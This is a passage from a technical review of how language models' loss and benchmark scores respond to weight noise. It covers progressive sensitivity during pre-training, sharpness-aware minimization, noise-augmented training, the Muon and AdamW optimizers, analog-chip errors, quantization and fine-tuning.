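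In the linear network, sensitivity grows because curvature grows. The Hessian trace after n features is

4d · (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σₙ)

so every new feature increases it. This resembles progressive sharpening, which Cohen and colleagues observed in real networks at a fixed learning rate. With full-batch gradient descent, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian climbs until it reaches the edge of stability, at about 2/η for a learning rate of η.

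The average effect of random noise depends on the Hessian's trace, so the largest eigenvalue alone is a poor guide to it. Springer and colleagues note that other measures of the Hessian's size behave similarly to the largest eigenvalue, including the trace norm, which is the sum of the eigenvalues' absolute values. The trace norm equals the trace only if no eigenvalues are negative, so it is still not quite the quantity that determines the noise's average effect.

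Progressive sharpening may explain why the learning rate schedule matters. A high learning rate puts a low limit on the largest eigenvalue, and reducing the rate raises that limit. If the learning rate falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the limit rises from 200 to 2,000, so curvature can grow further as training continues. Higher peak rates and shorter annealing would then leave a model flatter, as Watts and colleagues found. The limit doesn't apply in this simple form to AdamW, so the numbers are only a guide.

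Springer and colleagues regard progressive sensitivity as a broader phenomenon than progressive sharpening, because sharpening doesn't explain why large noise raises the loss more than the quadratic approximation predicts.

Their comparison supports an excess over the quadratic prediction at each of three token budgets, but it doesn't establish that the excess grows relative to that prediction with training. A separate cause of progressive sensitivity would require such growth. If the measured rise were always three times the quadratic prediction, for example, growing curvature would still explain the whole trend across budgets. Separating the two explanations would require plotting the ratio of the measured rise to the quadratic prediction against the number of tokens.

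Results from fine-tuning directions are mixed. Watts and colleagues fine-tuned 60-million-parameter models on the StarCoder code dataset and measured curvature along the direction in which the weights moved. The curvature increased with the number of pre-training tokens, in line with progressive sharpening. However, the quadratic prediction usually overestimated the resulting loss, and by more at larger pre-training budgets. Springer and colleagues had found that it underestimated the loss when they fine-tuned smaller models on news articles. So whether models become more sensitive than sharpening explains seems to depend on the direction and length of the step, and the random-noise comparison is the better evidence that they do.

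### Pythia under absolute and relative noise

More independent evidence comes from Urdshals and colleagues, who added noise to Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used checkpoints from training steps 2,000 to 90,000 and left out later ones because the original runs appeared to become unstable. Each step processes about 2.1 million tokens, so these checkpoints cover roughly 4 to 190 billion tokens, similar to the range Springer and colleagues used.

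Under relative noise, the critical noise scale mostly fell as training went on, so it took a smaller percentage error in the weights of a longer-trained model to raise the loss by the chosen amount. The pattern was less clear under absolute noise.

Their main interest was a measure of complexity called the local learning coefficient, which describes how quickly the region of good weights shrinks as one demands a lower loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε above that of the trained model. For small ε,

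V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where λ is the local learning coefficient, c is a constant and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. The power of ε matters most. A larger λ means that the region shrinks faster, so the model needs more precise weights.

For one weight with the loss w², the condition w² ≤ ε holds on an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. For w⁴ the length is 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. Reducing ε by a factor of 10,000 shrinks the first interval a hundredfold and the second only tenfold. If d weights all have quadratic curvature, then λ = d/2, however strong the curvature is. λ is smaller when some directions are flat to second order, and neural networks differ most from simple statistical models in having such directions.

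No one can calculate λ exactly for a large transformer, so the researchers estimated it by sampling weights near the trained ones:

estimated λ = nβ · (average loss of the sampled weights − loss of the trained weights)

Here n is the number of data samples and β sets how strongly the sampling favors low loss. Urdshals and colleagues used nβ = 30. Like a noise test, the estimate depends on how much the loss rises near the trained weights. But this procedure samples low-loss weights more often, whereas Gaussian noise is drawn without regard to the loss. The estimate is also slow to compute, taking about 3.5 hours on a high-end graphics processor for one checkpoint of the largest model.

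The estimated coefficient rose smoothly during training in all but the three smallest Pythia models. Under relative noise, the critical noise scale mostly fell as the coefficient rose. Both measurements suggest that longer training produces models that depend on more precise weights. The measurements aren't fully independent, because both are based on loss around the same point. Urdshals and colleagues also warn that the coefficient estimates depend on the sampling settings and probably differ from the true values.

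Pythia extends the finding to models about 75 times larger than those in the controlled experiment, and to a different developer's training recipe. Its checkpoints also cover an earlier part of training, from about 0.6 to 27 tokens per parameter for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, so sensitivity can grow without heavy overtraining. But each model's checkpoints come from a single run with a falling learning rate, the confound that Springer and colleagues designed their experiment to avoid.

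### Basins that widen during training

Chen and colleagues tracked the basin through pre-training and say that it emerges and gradually widens. They give no widths or token counts in their discussion. They suggest that over-training may be useful because the basin might keep growing after the loss has almost stopped improving, which would protect the model during later fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion.

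Chen and colleagues favor the randomness of training as the explanation. Each step uses a small batch of data, so the gradient is noisy. Theoretical work suggests that this noise tends to push a model toward flatter regions, because it makes it hard for the weights to stay in a sharp valley.

Gradient noise should reduce sensitivity most when training has nearly converged and the weights can drift among solutions of similar loss. Liu and colleagues linked continued training beyond convergence to better transfer to new tasks. Springer and colleagues reply that this result doesn't contradict theirs, because web-scale pre-training rarely converges. The effect of gradient noise should also weaken as the learning rate approaches zero, because smaller steps move the weights less. Gradient noise could therefore plausibly lower sensitivity during some stages of training, but sensitivity won't necessarily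 keep falling in a run that is still learning and then anneals.

### Reconciling wider basins with higher sensitivity

The simplest explanation is that the groups used different measures. Chen and colleagues define a basin by how the model's answers score, while Springer and colleagues measure perplexity on web text. A model can become more robust on one measure and less robust on the other.

In the earlier toy calculation, 65% of 200-token answers survived when the best token led by 2 logits and noise changed this lead with a standard deviation of 0.7. Suppose this describes an early checkpoint, and that at a later checkpoint the lead is 4 logits and the same weight noise changes it with a standard deviation of 1.2. About 92% of answers would then survive, because the lead grew by a larger factor than the effect of the noise.

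Web text also contains many positions where a good model remains uncertain. At a position where two tokens are equally likely, the early noise raises the average loss by about 0.06 nats and the later noise by 0.16. The increase in loss has nearly tripled, even though the benchmark answers have become less likely to change under noise. The example shows that wider basins and progressive sensitivity can occur in the same model, but whether real models behave this way has to be tested.

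Chen and colleagues rescale each curve in their plots so that the best score becomes 0 and the worst becomes 1, which could add to the effect. On a four-choice test, where guessing scores 0.25, a drop of 0.01 takes up 20% of the plot's height for an early checkpoint that scores 0.30, but 2% for a later one that scores 0.75. The later curve looks flatter even though noise lowered both scores by the same amount. This matters only if the plot of training checkpoints uses the same rescaling as the others.

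Growing weights could widen the basin too, because noise of a fixed absolute size becomes smaller relative to the weights. Suppose the typical weight grows from 0.02 to 0.03 while the critical relative noise falls from 20% to 16%. The critical absolute noise then rises from 0.0040 to 0.0048, so the model becomes more fragile in the relative test but less fragile in the absolute one. Changes in weight size probably also explain Pythia's mixed results under absolute noise.

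Weight growth can't be the full explanation, because Springer and colleagues also kept the noise fixed while the trained weights changed. If the weights in their models grew, sensitivity rose despite this, but if weight decay shrank them, that may have contributed to the rise. Testing the same models with noise scaled to the size of their weights would settle whether the change in weight size affected the result.

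The two groups also distribute the noise differently among the layers, which in principle could reverse a trend on its own. Suppose two layers have initial standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.05. During training, the Hessian trace of the first falls from 10,000 to 4,000 and that of the second rises from 2,000 to 4,000. The predicted damage from equal noise falls by a third, since the total trace drops from 12,000 to 8,000. With noise scaled by initialization, the predicted damage rises by 29%, because the second layer receives more noise than the first. The isotropic-noise results of Watts and colleagues make this explanation less likely, since they suggest that sensitivity grows even without the layer scaling.

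Model size is a less likely explanation. Chen and colleagues find that basins become clearer in larger models, and the models in the controlled experiment are much smaller than theirs. But under relative noise, the Pythia models mostly became more sensitive as pre-training continued, across a wide range of sizes up to 6.9 billion parameters. Size may affect how fast sensitivity grows without determining whether it grows.

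The stage of training could matter more. A model that still answers at chance level has no capability to lose, so it has no meaningful basin until its score rises. Widening that begins at this point is weak evidence of what happens thousands of tokens per parameter later. Springer and colleagues studied only the later stage for their small models. The suggestion that over-training may help extends a trend into a range where they observed damage to perplexity.

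The falling learning rate is unlikely to explain the widening. Within a single run, later checkpoints have lower learning rates, which should allow more curvature and narrow the basin. If Chen and colleagues used checkpoints from a single run, the basin widened despite this effect. On public checkpoints, the same effect favors progressive sensitivity, so separately annealed models are better evidence for it than any number of checkpoints from one run.

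The available results therefore suggest that, under common training recipes, longer pre-training makes loss on pre-training text more sensitive to weight noise. The evidence for a general benefit from over-training is weaker. The results also don't establish that the extra tokens are the only cause of the increased sensitivity. To separate the possible causes, one could take several checkpoints from one long run at a constant learning rate, anneal a copy of each over the same number of tokens, and measure both loss and benchmark answers under absolute and relative noise.

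## Whether model size and training method change sensitivity

Larger models keep their benchmark scores under stronger noise, and several training methods reduce sensitivity. The evidence about training methods is better, because those experiments hold the model's size and training data fixed.

### Larger Qwen models

Chen and colleagues added noise to six Qwen2.5 chat models of different sizes. The scores of the smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, declined smoothly without a plateau. The 7-billion-parameter model had a clear basin, and the 32-billion-parameter model had one nearly twice as wide in σ. The difference in distance is larger because the length of the noise is σ√d, where d is the number of weights. Doubling σ in a model with 4.6 times as many weights moves it about 4.3 times as far.

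The comparison uses scores for written answers, so it doesn't show that noise raises loss less in larger models than in smaller ones. Larger models may simply rate their chosen tokens further above the alternatives, and rescaling the curves makes small drops in weak models' scores look larger.

The length of pre-training could also explain part of the trend. If the developers trained every size on the same number of tokens, the smallest model had 64 times as many training tokens per parameter as the largest. Progressive sensitivity could then make the smallest model more fragile even if size had no effect. A cleaner test would give every size the same number of tokens per parameter. Watts and colleagues trained models of 20, 60 and 150 million parameters this way, but used them to compare training methods and drew no conclusion about how size affects sensitivity.

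### The same σ in narrow and wide models

Chen and colleagues measured σ in the weights' own units for every model size. Whether this allows a fair comparison between sizes depends on how large the weights are. In a layer where each output adds up n inputs of typical size 1, weights of typical size s produce outputs of about s√n, and noise adds an error of about σ√n. Many initialization schemes set s near 1/√n, which keeps the outputs near 1 at any width. At σ = 0.002, the error is then about 6% of the output for n = 1,000 and 13% for n = 4,000.

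With that scaling, the same σ is a harsher test for wider models, so the measured basins understate how much relative noise the larger models tolerate. But some developers initialize models of every width with the same standard deviation, and training then changes the weights further. If the larger Qwen models ended up with larger weights, the same σ was a milder test for them. Chen and colleagues don't report weight sizes, but the weights are public, so anyone could repeat the comparison with relative noise.

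### Differences between families and skills

Basins also differ between models of similar size. Chen and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model on general knowledge, math, coding and safety. They found that in the Llama and Qwen models, the safety basin was about as wide as the general-knowledge basin, while the coding basin was narrower. In the Mistral model, the safety basin was much narrower than the general-knowledge basin.

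These are rough judgments from plots with one noise draw per model. Even in Qwen2.5-7B, the raw safety score starts to fall at weaker noise than the general-knowledge score does. The comparison also can't show why the model families differ, because the three developers used different data and post-training.

Three models that accept both images and text also had basins. Their ability to read text in pictures withstood more noise than their safety or their ability to answer chart questions and expert-level questions. Chen and colleagues suggest that the more fragile skills come from later stages of training. Task difficulty could also explain the difference, as it could for the text benchmarks.

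### How sharpness-aware minimization works

Developers can also train a model to be less sensitive. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced, changes each training step:

1. Calculate the gradient g of the loss on the current batch.
2. Climb a distance ρ along the gradient to the temporary weights θ + ρg/‖g‖, where the loss is usually higher.
3. Calculate the gradient again at the temporary weights.
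4. Return to the original weights θ and update them with the second gradient.

For the earlier example loss, 50a² + ½b², the gradient at a = 0.1 and b = 1 is (10, 1). With ρ = 0.05, the climb moves a to about 0.15 and hardly changes b, so the second gradient is about (15, 1). The update moves a, the sharply curved weight, about 50% further than an ordinary step would, and moves b about the same distance as an ordinary step.

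For a small climb, the second gradient is approximately

g + ρHg/‖g‖

which is the gradient of L + ρ‖g‖. SAM thus penalizes the length of the gradient. On a random batch the gradient is rarely zero, even after the average loss has stopped falling, and it tends to be longer where the loss curves more sharply. The penalty therefore steers training toward flatter regions. Each step needs two gradients, which roughly doubles the cost of training.

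SAM moves the weights up the gradient, while a noise test moves them in random directions, so SAM might not lower the Hessian trace. Watts and colleagues cite theoretical work in which SAM reduces the trace when each batch has one example, and the largest eigenvalue when each batch is the whole dataset. They used batches of 256 sequences, which fall between these extremes.

Direct measurements suggest that sharpness-minimizing methods do lower the trace of the Hessian. *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM* (2025) compared trained language models and found that every such method it tested gave a lower trace and a lower largest eigenvalue than AdamW. Plain SAM reduced the largest eigenvalue the most, but its validation loss was worse than AdamW's, so a flatter model can still be a worse language model.

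### SAM under weight noise

Watts and colleagues trained models of all three sizes with AdamW and with SAM, using ρ = 0.05. In their noise test, σ ranged from 0.009 to 0.025 in units of each layer's root-mean-square weight, so the strongest noise changed a typical weight by about 2.5%. They call the noise isotropic, but this is true only within each layer, so their results don't show what would happen if every layer received noise of the same absolute size.

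At σ = 0.025, the 60-million-parameter SAM models had a lower loss than the AdamW models, and this gap widened with the token budget. The 20-million and 150-million-parameter models showed similar trends. Watts and colleagues plot the losses but don't list the values, and they don't report how much the losses vary between noise draws or training seeds. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, because the pattern appears at three model sizes, each with separate training runs for several token budgets.

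Without noise, SAM's loss was similar to AdamW's or worse, so a better starting point can't explain its advantage. Slower learning might explain it, because if a SAM model resembled an AdamW model from earlier in training, progressive sensitivity alone would make it less fragile. Watts and colleagues tested this explanation for fine-tuning by comparing models with equal pre-training loss, and SAM kept its advantage. They did not make the same comparison for weight noise.

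### Peak learning rate and annealing

Watts and colleagues found that higher peak learning rates reduced sensitivity in AdamW models trained with peak rates from 0.0001 to 0.003. A rate of 0.0003 gave the lowest loss without noise, so a developer who chooses the rate by that loss would miss the more robust settings. Larger weights can't explain the lower sensitivity, because the noise grew in proportion to the weights.

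The same researchers tuned the peak learning rate for each token budget, and the best rate for the 60-million-parameter model fell from 0.001 at 12 billion tokens to 0.0003 at 192 billion. Part of the AdamW models' growing sensitivity may therefore come from lower learning rates rather than extra tokens. Springer and colleagues' controlled experiment avoids this problem because it used the same peak rate at every budget.

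Both methods used the same learning rate, which the researchers had chosen to give AdamW the lowest loss, so the tuning doesn't favor SAM at any given budget. But the tuning could have contributed to the widening gap between the methods if SAM helps more at low learning rates.

Shorter annealing has a benefit, but it also somewhat raises the loss without weight noise. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) describes a "depth–flatness trade-off" of this kind. Noisier training steps tend to lead to wide basins, while less noisy steps tend to lead to deeper regions, where the loss is lower. This noise is the randomness of the training batches. A high learning rate amplifies its effect on the weights and annealing reduces it, which would explain both results.

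Because annealing has so much influence, Watts and colleagues also tried using SAM only during annealing, the last 10% of training. This adds about 10% to the compute, compared with 100% for using SAM throughout, and it preserved much of SAM's benefit for later fine-tuning.

### Training on noisy weights

Chen and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the weights during training. Their Gaussian-augmented optimizer (GO) minimizes the average loss of noisy copies of the model:

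L_GO(θ) = E[L(θ + ε)]

Each training step has three parts:

1. Draw a batch of text and fresh Gaussian noise ε for each example.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss at the noisy weights θ + ε.
3. Use an ordinary optimizer to apply that gradient to the original weights θ.

GO resembles SAM, but it takes a random step instead of one that increases the loss, and it needs only one gradient calculation per example. Its objective is the ordinary loss plus the average increase in loss under noise. For small σ, GO therefore penalizes σ²/2 times the Hessian trace. For larger σ, it also penalizes any increase beyond the quadratic prediction.

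Chen and colleagues trained a GPT-2-style model with 127 million parameters on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They used noise with σ = 0.01 in the weights' own units, which moves the weights a distance of about 113. They compared GO with SAM at ρ = 0.1 and ρ = 1.0. SAM moves the weights much less, but in a far more harmful direction.

They also tested continuous dropout, which multiplies each activation by a random number with a mean of 1. Multiplying an activation by 1.1 has the same effect as multiplying every weight that receives it by 1.1. Continuous dropout is therefore a kind of relative noise, except that all the weights receiving the same activation share one random factor.

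The table shows each model's loss in nats after 40,000 training steps, or about 160 tokens per parameter. The number after continuous dropout is the standard deviation of its random factors.

| Training method | No noise | σ = 0.010 | σ = 0.015 | σ = 0.020 | σ = 0.035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.05 | 3.13 | 3.29 | 3.68 | 7.41 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 3.06 | 3.13 | 3.23 | 3.47 | 6.62 |
| SAM, ρ = 1.0 | 3.08 | 3.12 | 3.19 | 3.32 | 5.01 |
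| Continuous dropout, 0.1 | 3.06 | 3.10 | 3.15 | 3.25 | 4.97 |
| Continuous dropout, 0.4 | 3.23 | 3.24 | 3.26 | 3.30 | 3.72 |
| GO, σ = 0.01 | 3.11 | 3.13 | 3.15 | 3.19 | 3.52 |

GO has by far the lowest loss under severe noise, but mild dropout is better at σ = 0.010 and equally good at 0.015. At σ = 0.020, strong dropout's loss rises by 0.07 nats, slightly less than GO's 0.08, but it remains higher than GO's because it started 0.12 nats higher.

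Mild dropout and SAM with ρ = 0.1 give the fairest comparisons with AdamW, because all three models start with losses within 0.01 nats of one another. At σ = 0.020, the loss rises by 0.63 nats for AdamW, 0.41 for SAM and 0.19 for dropout. These differences would still be clear if single noise draws varied by 10%. Chen and colleagues don't report the spread between training seeds, so we don't know how much sensitivity varies between repeated runs of the same method. Still, their SAM result supports that of Watts and colleagues, a separate research group that used a different training dataset and noise scaling.

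GO's starting loss is 0.06 nats above AdamW's. An AdamW model stopped early at the same loss as GO would probably be less sensitive than the finished one, so the table may overstate the benefit of training with noise. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference at σ = 0.035, where the loss is 3.52 for GO and 7.41 for AdamW.

GO also has an advantage in this test because it trains on the same kind of noise. It tolerates noise 3.5 times its training scale of σ = 0.01, so it isn't adapted only to that scale, but a test with relative noise might favor dropout. SAM doesn't train on random noise, so its improvement is better evidence that a method can reduce sensitivity without training on the kind of noise used in the test.

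At small noise scales, the losses fit Hessian traces of about 1,600 for AdamW, 800 for SAM with ρ = 1.0, and 400 for GO. At σ = 0.035, the measured rise in loss is about 4.4 times the quadratic prediction for AdamW, 3.9 times for SAM and 1.7 times for GO. Compared with AdamW, SAM therefore roughly halved the curvature at the trained weights but left the ratio of measured to predicted rise almost unchanged, while GO reduced both. These estimates are approximate because the published losses are rounded.

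GO learns more slowly at first but later partly catches up. After 300,000 steps its loss was 2.97, compared with 2.94 for AdamW. At that point, GO scored higher than AdamW on SST-2, a sentiment classification test (57.7% against 51.4%), but lower on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text (38.0% against 40.2%). The SST-2 gain is weak evidence about general ability, since guessing would score about 50%.

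### Muon, AdamW and weight decay

Muon is a newer optimizer that updates each weight matrix as a whole, whereas AdamW adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Muon keeps a running total of each matrix's past gradients, weighted toward recent ones, and sets all the singular values of that total to about 1, so the update is about equally strong in every singular direction.

Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, trained models with 30 to 600 million parameters using Muon and AdamW. They then added noise to the weights with σ = 0.02, in units of each matrix's root-mean-square weight, and averaged the loss over three draws. The noise raised the loss of the Muon models more than that of the AdamW models at every token budget tested, and the difference grew with the budget.

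Models trained with Muon had a lower loss before noise was added, so at small token budgets they could still have the lower loss afterward. At larger budgets, models trained with AdamW had the lower loss after noise. When the noise was strong enough, this reversal occurred at smaller token budgets in larger models.

The cause is also uncertain because the models had different losses before noise was added. Muon may produce more fragile weights, or models trained with it may learn more from the same text and so reach the sensitive stage of training sooner. Comparing models with equal loss before noise would help separate these explanations. Testing models from both optimizers with absolute noise would show whether the result depends on the size of their weights.

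Li and colleagues relate noise tolerance to a quantity they call the margin-to-spread ratio (MSR):

MSR = (correct logit − average wrong logit) / standard deviation of the wrong logits

A higher ratio places the correct token farther above the typical wrong one. If independent noise of standard deviation s is added to the logits, and the wrong logits have standard deviation κ, the average share of wrong tokens that stay below the correct one is at least

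MSR² / (MSR² + 1 + 2s²/κ²)

With an MSR of 5 and noise as large as the spread, the formula gives 89%. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, up to about 11,000 wrong tokens could still score higher than the correct one, so the formula doesn't guarantee that the model's top prediction stays the same.

In practice, the MSR correlates closely with noise tolerance. Li and colleagues ranked 72 checkpoints by MSR and by the critical noise scale, at which loss rises by 0.05 or 0.1 nats. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.83 for both thresholds. Among models trained with the same optimizer, it was higher, at 0.87 to 0.89 for AdamW and 0.92 to 0.93 for Muon.

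The MSR explains the difference between the optimizers less well. At small token budgets, models trained with Muon have the higher MSR, yet noise raises their loss more. One possible reason is that Li and colleagues calculate the MSR only from positions where the model predicts the next token correctly, whereas the loss includes every position.

Their theory uses a single matrix that stores associations between pairs of random vectors. It compares Muon with plain gradient descent, which is easier to analyze than AdamW. After one training step with many associations per dimension, the MSR of gradient descent divided by Muon's is approximately

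(3π/8) · (1 − 0.9/γ)

where γ is the number of associations per dimension. The ratio approaches 1.18 as γ grows, so gradient descent eventually has the advantage.

In simulations with 10,000 steps, gradient descent also became the more noise-tolerant method as γ, the number of associations per dimension, grew. The crossover came at a γ of about 0.5 in a matrix with 128 dimensions, 1.3 with 256, and 11 with 512. Li and colleagues use γ to represent tokens per parameter, so the simulations reproduce the effect of more data on language models. They don't reproduce the effect of model size, because AdamW overtakes Muon earlier in larger language models, not later.

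Other optimizer comparisons provide less direct evidence. *MONA* (2026), which adds an acceleration term to Muon, measured the rise in loss after a step of length 0.001 along the gradient. After 500 training steps, the rise was 0.00063 for MONA and 0.00072 for Muon. Over such a short step, the rise depends mostly on the slope of the loss, so the difference is weak evidence about sensitivity to random noise.

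Weight decay may also affect sensitivity. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varied weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 in a 1-billion-parameter model, and stronger decay gave better results after fine-tuning at each of three learning rates. That experiment measured performance on new tasks, not resistance to noise. Stronger decay also tends to shrink the weights, so noise of a fixed absolute size would be larger relative to them. A noise test of these models could therefore give different results under absolute and relative scaling.

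## What noise resistance says about fine-tuning, quantization and attacks

Noise resistance is most informative about weight changes that are close to random. Errors in analog chips are the closest to Gaussian noise. Rounding errors from quantization are less random, changes from fine-tuning are less random still, and changes chosen to do harm have almost nothing in common with random noise.

### Errors in analog chips

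An analog chip stores each weight as the conductance of a memory cell. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026) describes how the chip multiplies a matrix by a vector. Each input arrives as a voltage, each cell passes a current proportional to its weight times that voltage, and the currents in a column add up to one output. This saves the energy of moving weights out of memory, but the conductances never exactly match the intended weights.

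*Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory* (2019) distinguishes write noise, the error introduced when the chip sets a conductance, from read noise, the fluctuation afterward. It treats the combined error as Gaussian. Random weight noise closely describes the errors in this kind of hardware.

The noise scale depends on the largest weight, because the chip maps the weights onto a fixed range of conductances:

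σ = (largest weight / largest conductance) × conductance noise

If the conductance noise is 2% of the range and the largest weight is 0.5, the noise on every weight has σ = 0.01, half the size of a typical weight of 0.02.

Karfakis and Gupta lower σ without retraining. They rotate each layer's weight matrix so that no weight is much larger than the rest, and undo the rotation digitally after the multiplication. In Qwen3-1.7B, this cut the median ratio of the largest weight to the root-mean-square weight by a factor of 2.9. A rotation leaves the layer's Hessian trace unchanged, so if conductance noise were constant, the loss increase predicted by the quadratic approximation would fall by a factor of 2.9², or about 8. The real gain differs because a device's noise depends on its conductance.

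In one study's simulation of a type of resistive memory, the average benchmark accuracy of Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, fell from 74.4% to 27.0% one day after programming. The study's full method restored it to 72.2%. Weight noise accounts for only part of the drop, since the simulated chip also converts each column's current into a 6-bit number and clips large values. Some memory also drifts, which weakens all the outputs of an array together. A single correcting factor can largely remove this shared error, but it can't remove noise that is independent for each weight.

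Feng, Ye and colleagues (*Beyond Autoregression*, 2026) fitted a noise model to errors measured on a flash-memory chip. The noise on a weight w has standard deviation k|w| + b, but their simulations drop b, so the noise is proportional to |w|. Each draw represents one programmed chip and stays fixed while the model writes its answer. They then ran the attention and feed-forward matrices of two models on 16 chips, and everything else digitally. The effective relative noise was 0.15. Accuracy on GSM8K, a grade-school math benchmark, fell from 0.748 to 0.512 for Llama-3-8B and from 0.702 to 0.628 for LLaDA-8B.

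LLaDA is a diffusion language model that starts with masked text and fills in the positions it is most confident about first, while Llama writes from left to right and can't revise a token. Feng and colleagues attribute much of LLaDA's advantage to delaying less certain choices. In a 45-million-parameter diffusion model, they forced a token choice either in the first round or eight rounds later, keeping the prompt and noise the same. Choosing later reduced a measure of subsequent mismatch from 0.835 to 0.265.

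When a model generates an answer, one wrong token becomes part of the context for all the tokens after it. A noise test that measures loss misses this effect because it gives the model the correct preceding text at every position. A small rise in loss can therefore accompany a large drop in accuracy on long math problems.

Delayed choices can't be the whole explanation, however. Feng and colleagues also compared 125-million-parameter models with matched training, and the chip raised the left-to-right model's loss by 0.024 nats and the diffusion model's by 0.006. Measuring that loss involves no committed choices. Longer pre-training may also contribute to the difference between the larger models. Llama-3-8B was trained on 6.5 times as many tokens as LLaDA-8B. Feng and colleagues find its fragility more surprising for that reason, but progressive sensitivity would predict that more pre-training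 makes a model more fragile.

Analog noise can also affect values that a weight-noise test doesn't directly perturb, such as those in the key-value cache, where a model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens. *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference on Analog Compute-In-Memory Systems* (2026) reports that noise in this cache raises perplexity in several language models.

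### Rounding to fewer bits

Rounding error never exceeds half a grid step, and the same weight always rounds the same way. Over many weights, though, the errors spread almost evenly between the two limits, so their standard deviation σ is about the grid step divided by √12. If the weights lie between −0.05 and 0.05, a 4-bit grid has 15 steps of 0.0067, which gives a σ of 0.0019. At 3 bits σ is 0.0041, and at 2 bits it is roughly 0.0096. The quadratic approximation therefore predicts an increase in loss 4.6 times as large at 3 bits as at 4 bits, and 25 times as large at 2 bits.

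*Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found a matching pattern across 76 quantized versions of ten models. Quantizing to 4 bits usually preserved performance, results at 3 bits varied widely, and 2 bits often destroyed most abilities. The table shows how much of their original benchmark performance Qwen3 models kept, after subtracting the score expected from guessing. The models were quantized with GPTQ, which compensates for rounding errors during the process.

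| Bits per weight | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.7% | 100.8% | 100.1% | 100.2% | 100.1% |
| 4 | 70.8% | 80.7% | 95.4% | 95.9% | 98.1% |
| 3 | 30.6% | 44.2% | 72.4% | 81.2% | 87.9% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 3.6% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 8.4% |

Larger models tolerate quantization to 3 or 4 bits better than smaller ones, but size no longer helps at 2 bits. Similarly, larger Qwen2.5 models have wider basins under random noise.

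The rounding method matters as much as the model. At 3 bits, Llama-3-8B kept 39.3% of its performance with plain rounding to the nearest grid value, but 88.5% with SpQR, which stores the most sensitive weights more precisely. A noise test on the original model gives the same result whichever method the developer plans to use.

Zhou and colleagues explain such differences with a signal-to-noise ratio for each output of a weight matrix, in decibels:

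ratio = M + S − N

M grows as the rounding error becomes smaller relative to the weights. S measures how strongly the task's activations excite the original weights, and N measures how strongly they excite the rounding error. For example, a neuron might have two inputs with mean squares of 9 and 1, and a weight error of length 0.1. The output error then has a mean square of 0.09 if the weight error falls entirely on the strong input, 0.01 if it falls entirely on the weak input, and 0.05 on average if its direction is random.

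Isotropic noise therefore fixes N at an average value, while a quantization method can raise or lower it. Zhou and colleagues found that plain rounding had both large errors and a high N, whereas SpQR did well on both. N was also higher on GSM8K than on ordinary text or commonsense questions, which is the main reason the ratio was lowest there. Noise of the right size would reproduce M but could miss this extra harm to math.

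Errors also grow or shrink on their way through the network. Zhou and colleagues approximate this by

Rₗ₊₁ ≈ GₗRₗ + Qₗ

where Rₗ is the accumulated error relative to the signal entering layer l, Qₗ is the new error from that layer, and Gₗ is the factor by which the layer amplifies what it receives. If each of 30 layers adds 0.001 and G is 1, the total is 0.03. If G is 1.1, it is 0.16. The smaller Qwen3 models amplified errors throughout their middle layers, while the larger ones mostly passed them on unchanged or slightly reduced. The same process would make small models more sensitive to random noise, so this is a plausible reason for the wider basins of large models.

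The best evidence that a noise test can predict quantization damage comes from Watts and colleagues, who tested the same models with both noise and quantization. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) made their 60-million-parameter models less sensitive to Gaussian noise and reduced the rise in loss from 4-bit quantization. After 24 billion training tokens, the loss rose by 0.14 nats for AdamW and 0.08 for SAM. At the highest token budgets, the rise was two to three times smaller for SAM than for AdamW. Higher peak learning rates and shorter annealing also reduced quantization damage.

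Watts and colleagues repeated the quantization test at a larger scale. They took OLMo-2-1B, which had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and trained two copies on another 50 billion, one with the usual recipe and one with SAM. The SAM copy lost 40% less benchmark performance when quantized to 4 bits. Before quantization, it scored 42.9 and the other copy scored 43.2. The researchers measured both drops from 43.2, so the comparison slightly favors the usual recipe.

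In these experiments, recipes that reduce noise sensitivity also tend to reduce rounding damage. That doesn't mean a noise test would correctly rank unrelated models from different developers, whose weights may differ in their outliers and values of N.

Adding noise during fine-tuning has a less consistent effect. *Jacobian-guided Noise Injection for Quantization Robustness in Large Language Models* adds noise to the scores inside the attention layers rather than to the weights. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the method lowered perplexity in 15 of 24 quantized settings for two 3-billion-parameter models and raised it in eight. Most of the increases were in Llama-3.2-3B, where perplexity rose in all four settings that used SpinQuant.

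### Fine-tuning after long pre-training

Springer and colleagues found the same trend with fine-tuning, which moves the weights along gradients, as with random noise. They fine-tuned their 30-million-parameter models on math, code and question-answering data, holding the learning rate fixed as they had σ. At each learning rate, perplexity on pre-training text rose more in models pre-trained on more tokens. Higher learning rates did more damage, and extra pre-training began to make the fine-tuned model worse at a smaller token budget.

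The parallel is not exact, because a fixed learning rate doesn't fix how far the weights move. Adaptive optimizers change each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, but successive steps can add up or cancel. Springer and colleagues offer no formal justification for treating the two as equivalent. If longer-trained models also moved further, part of the growing damage would come from the extra distance rather than from fragility.

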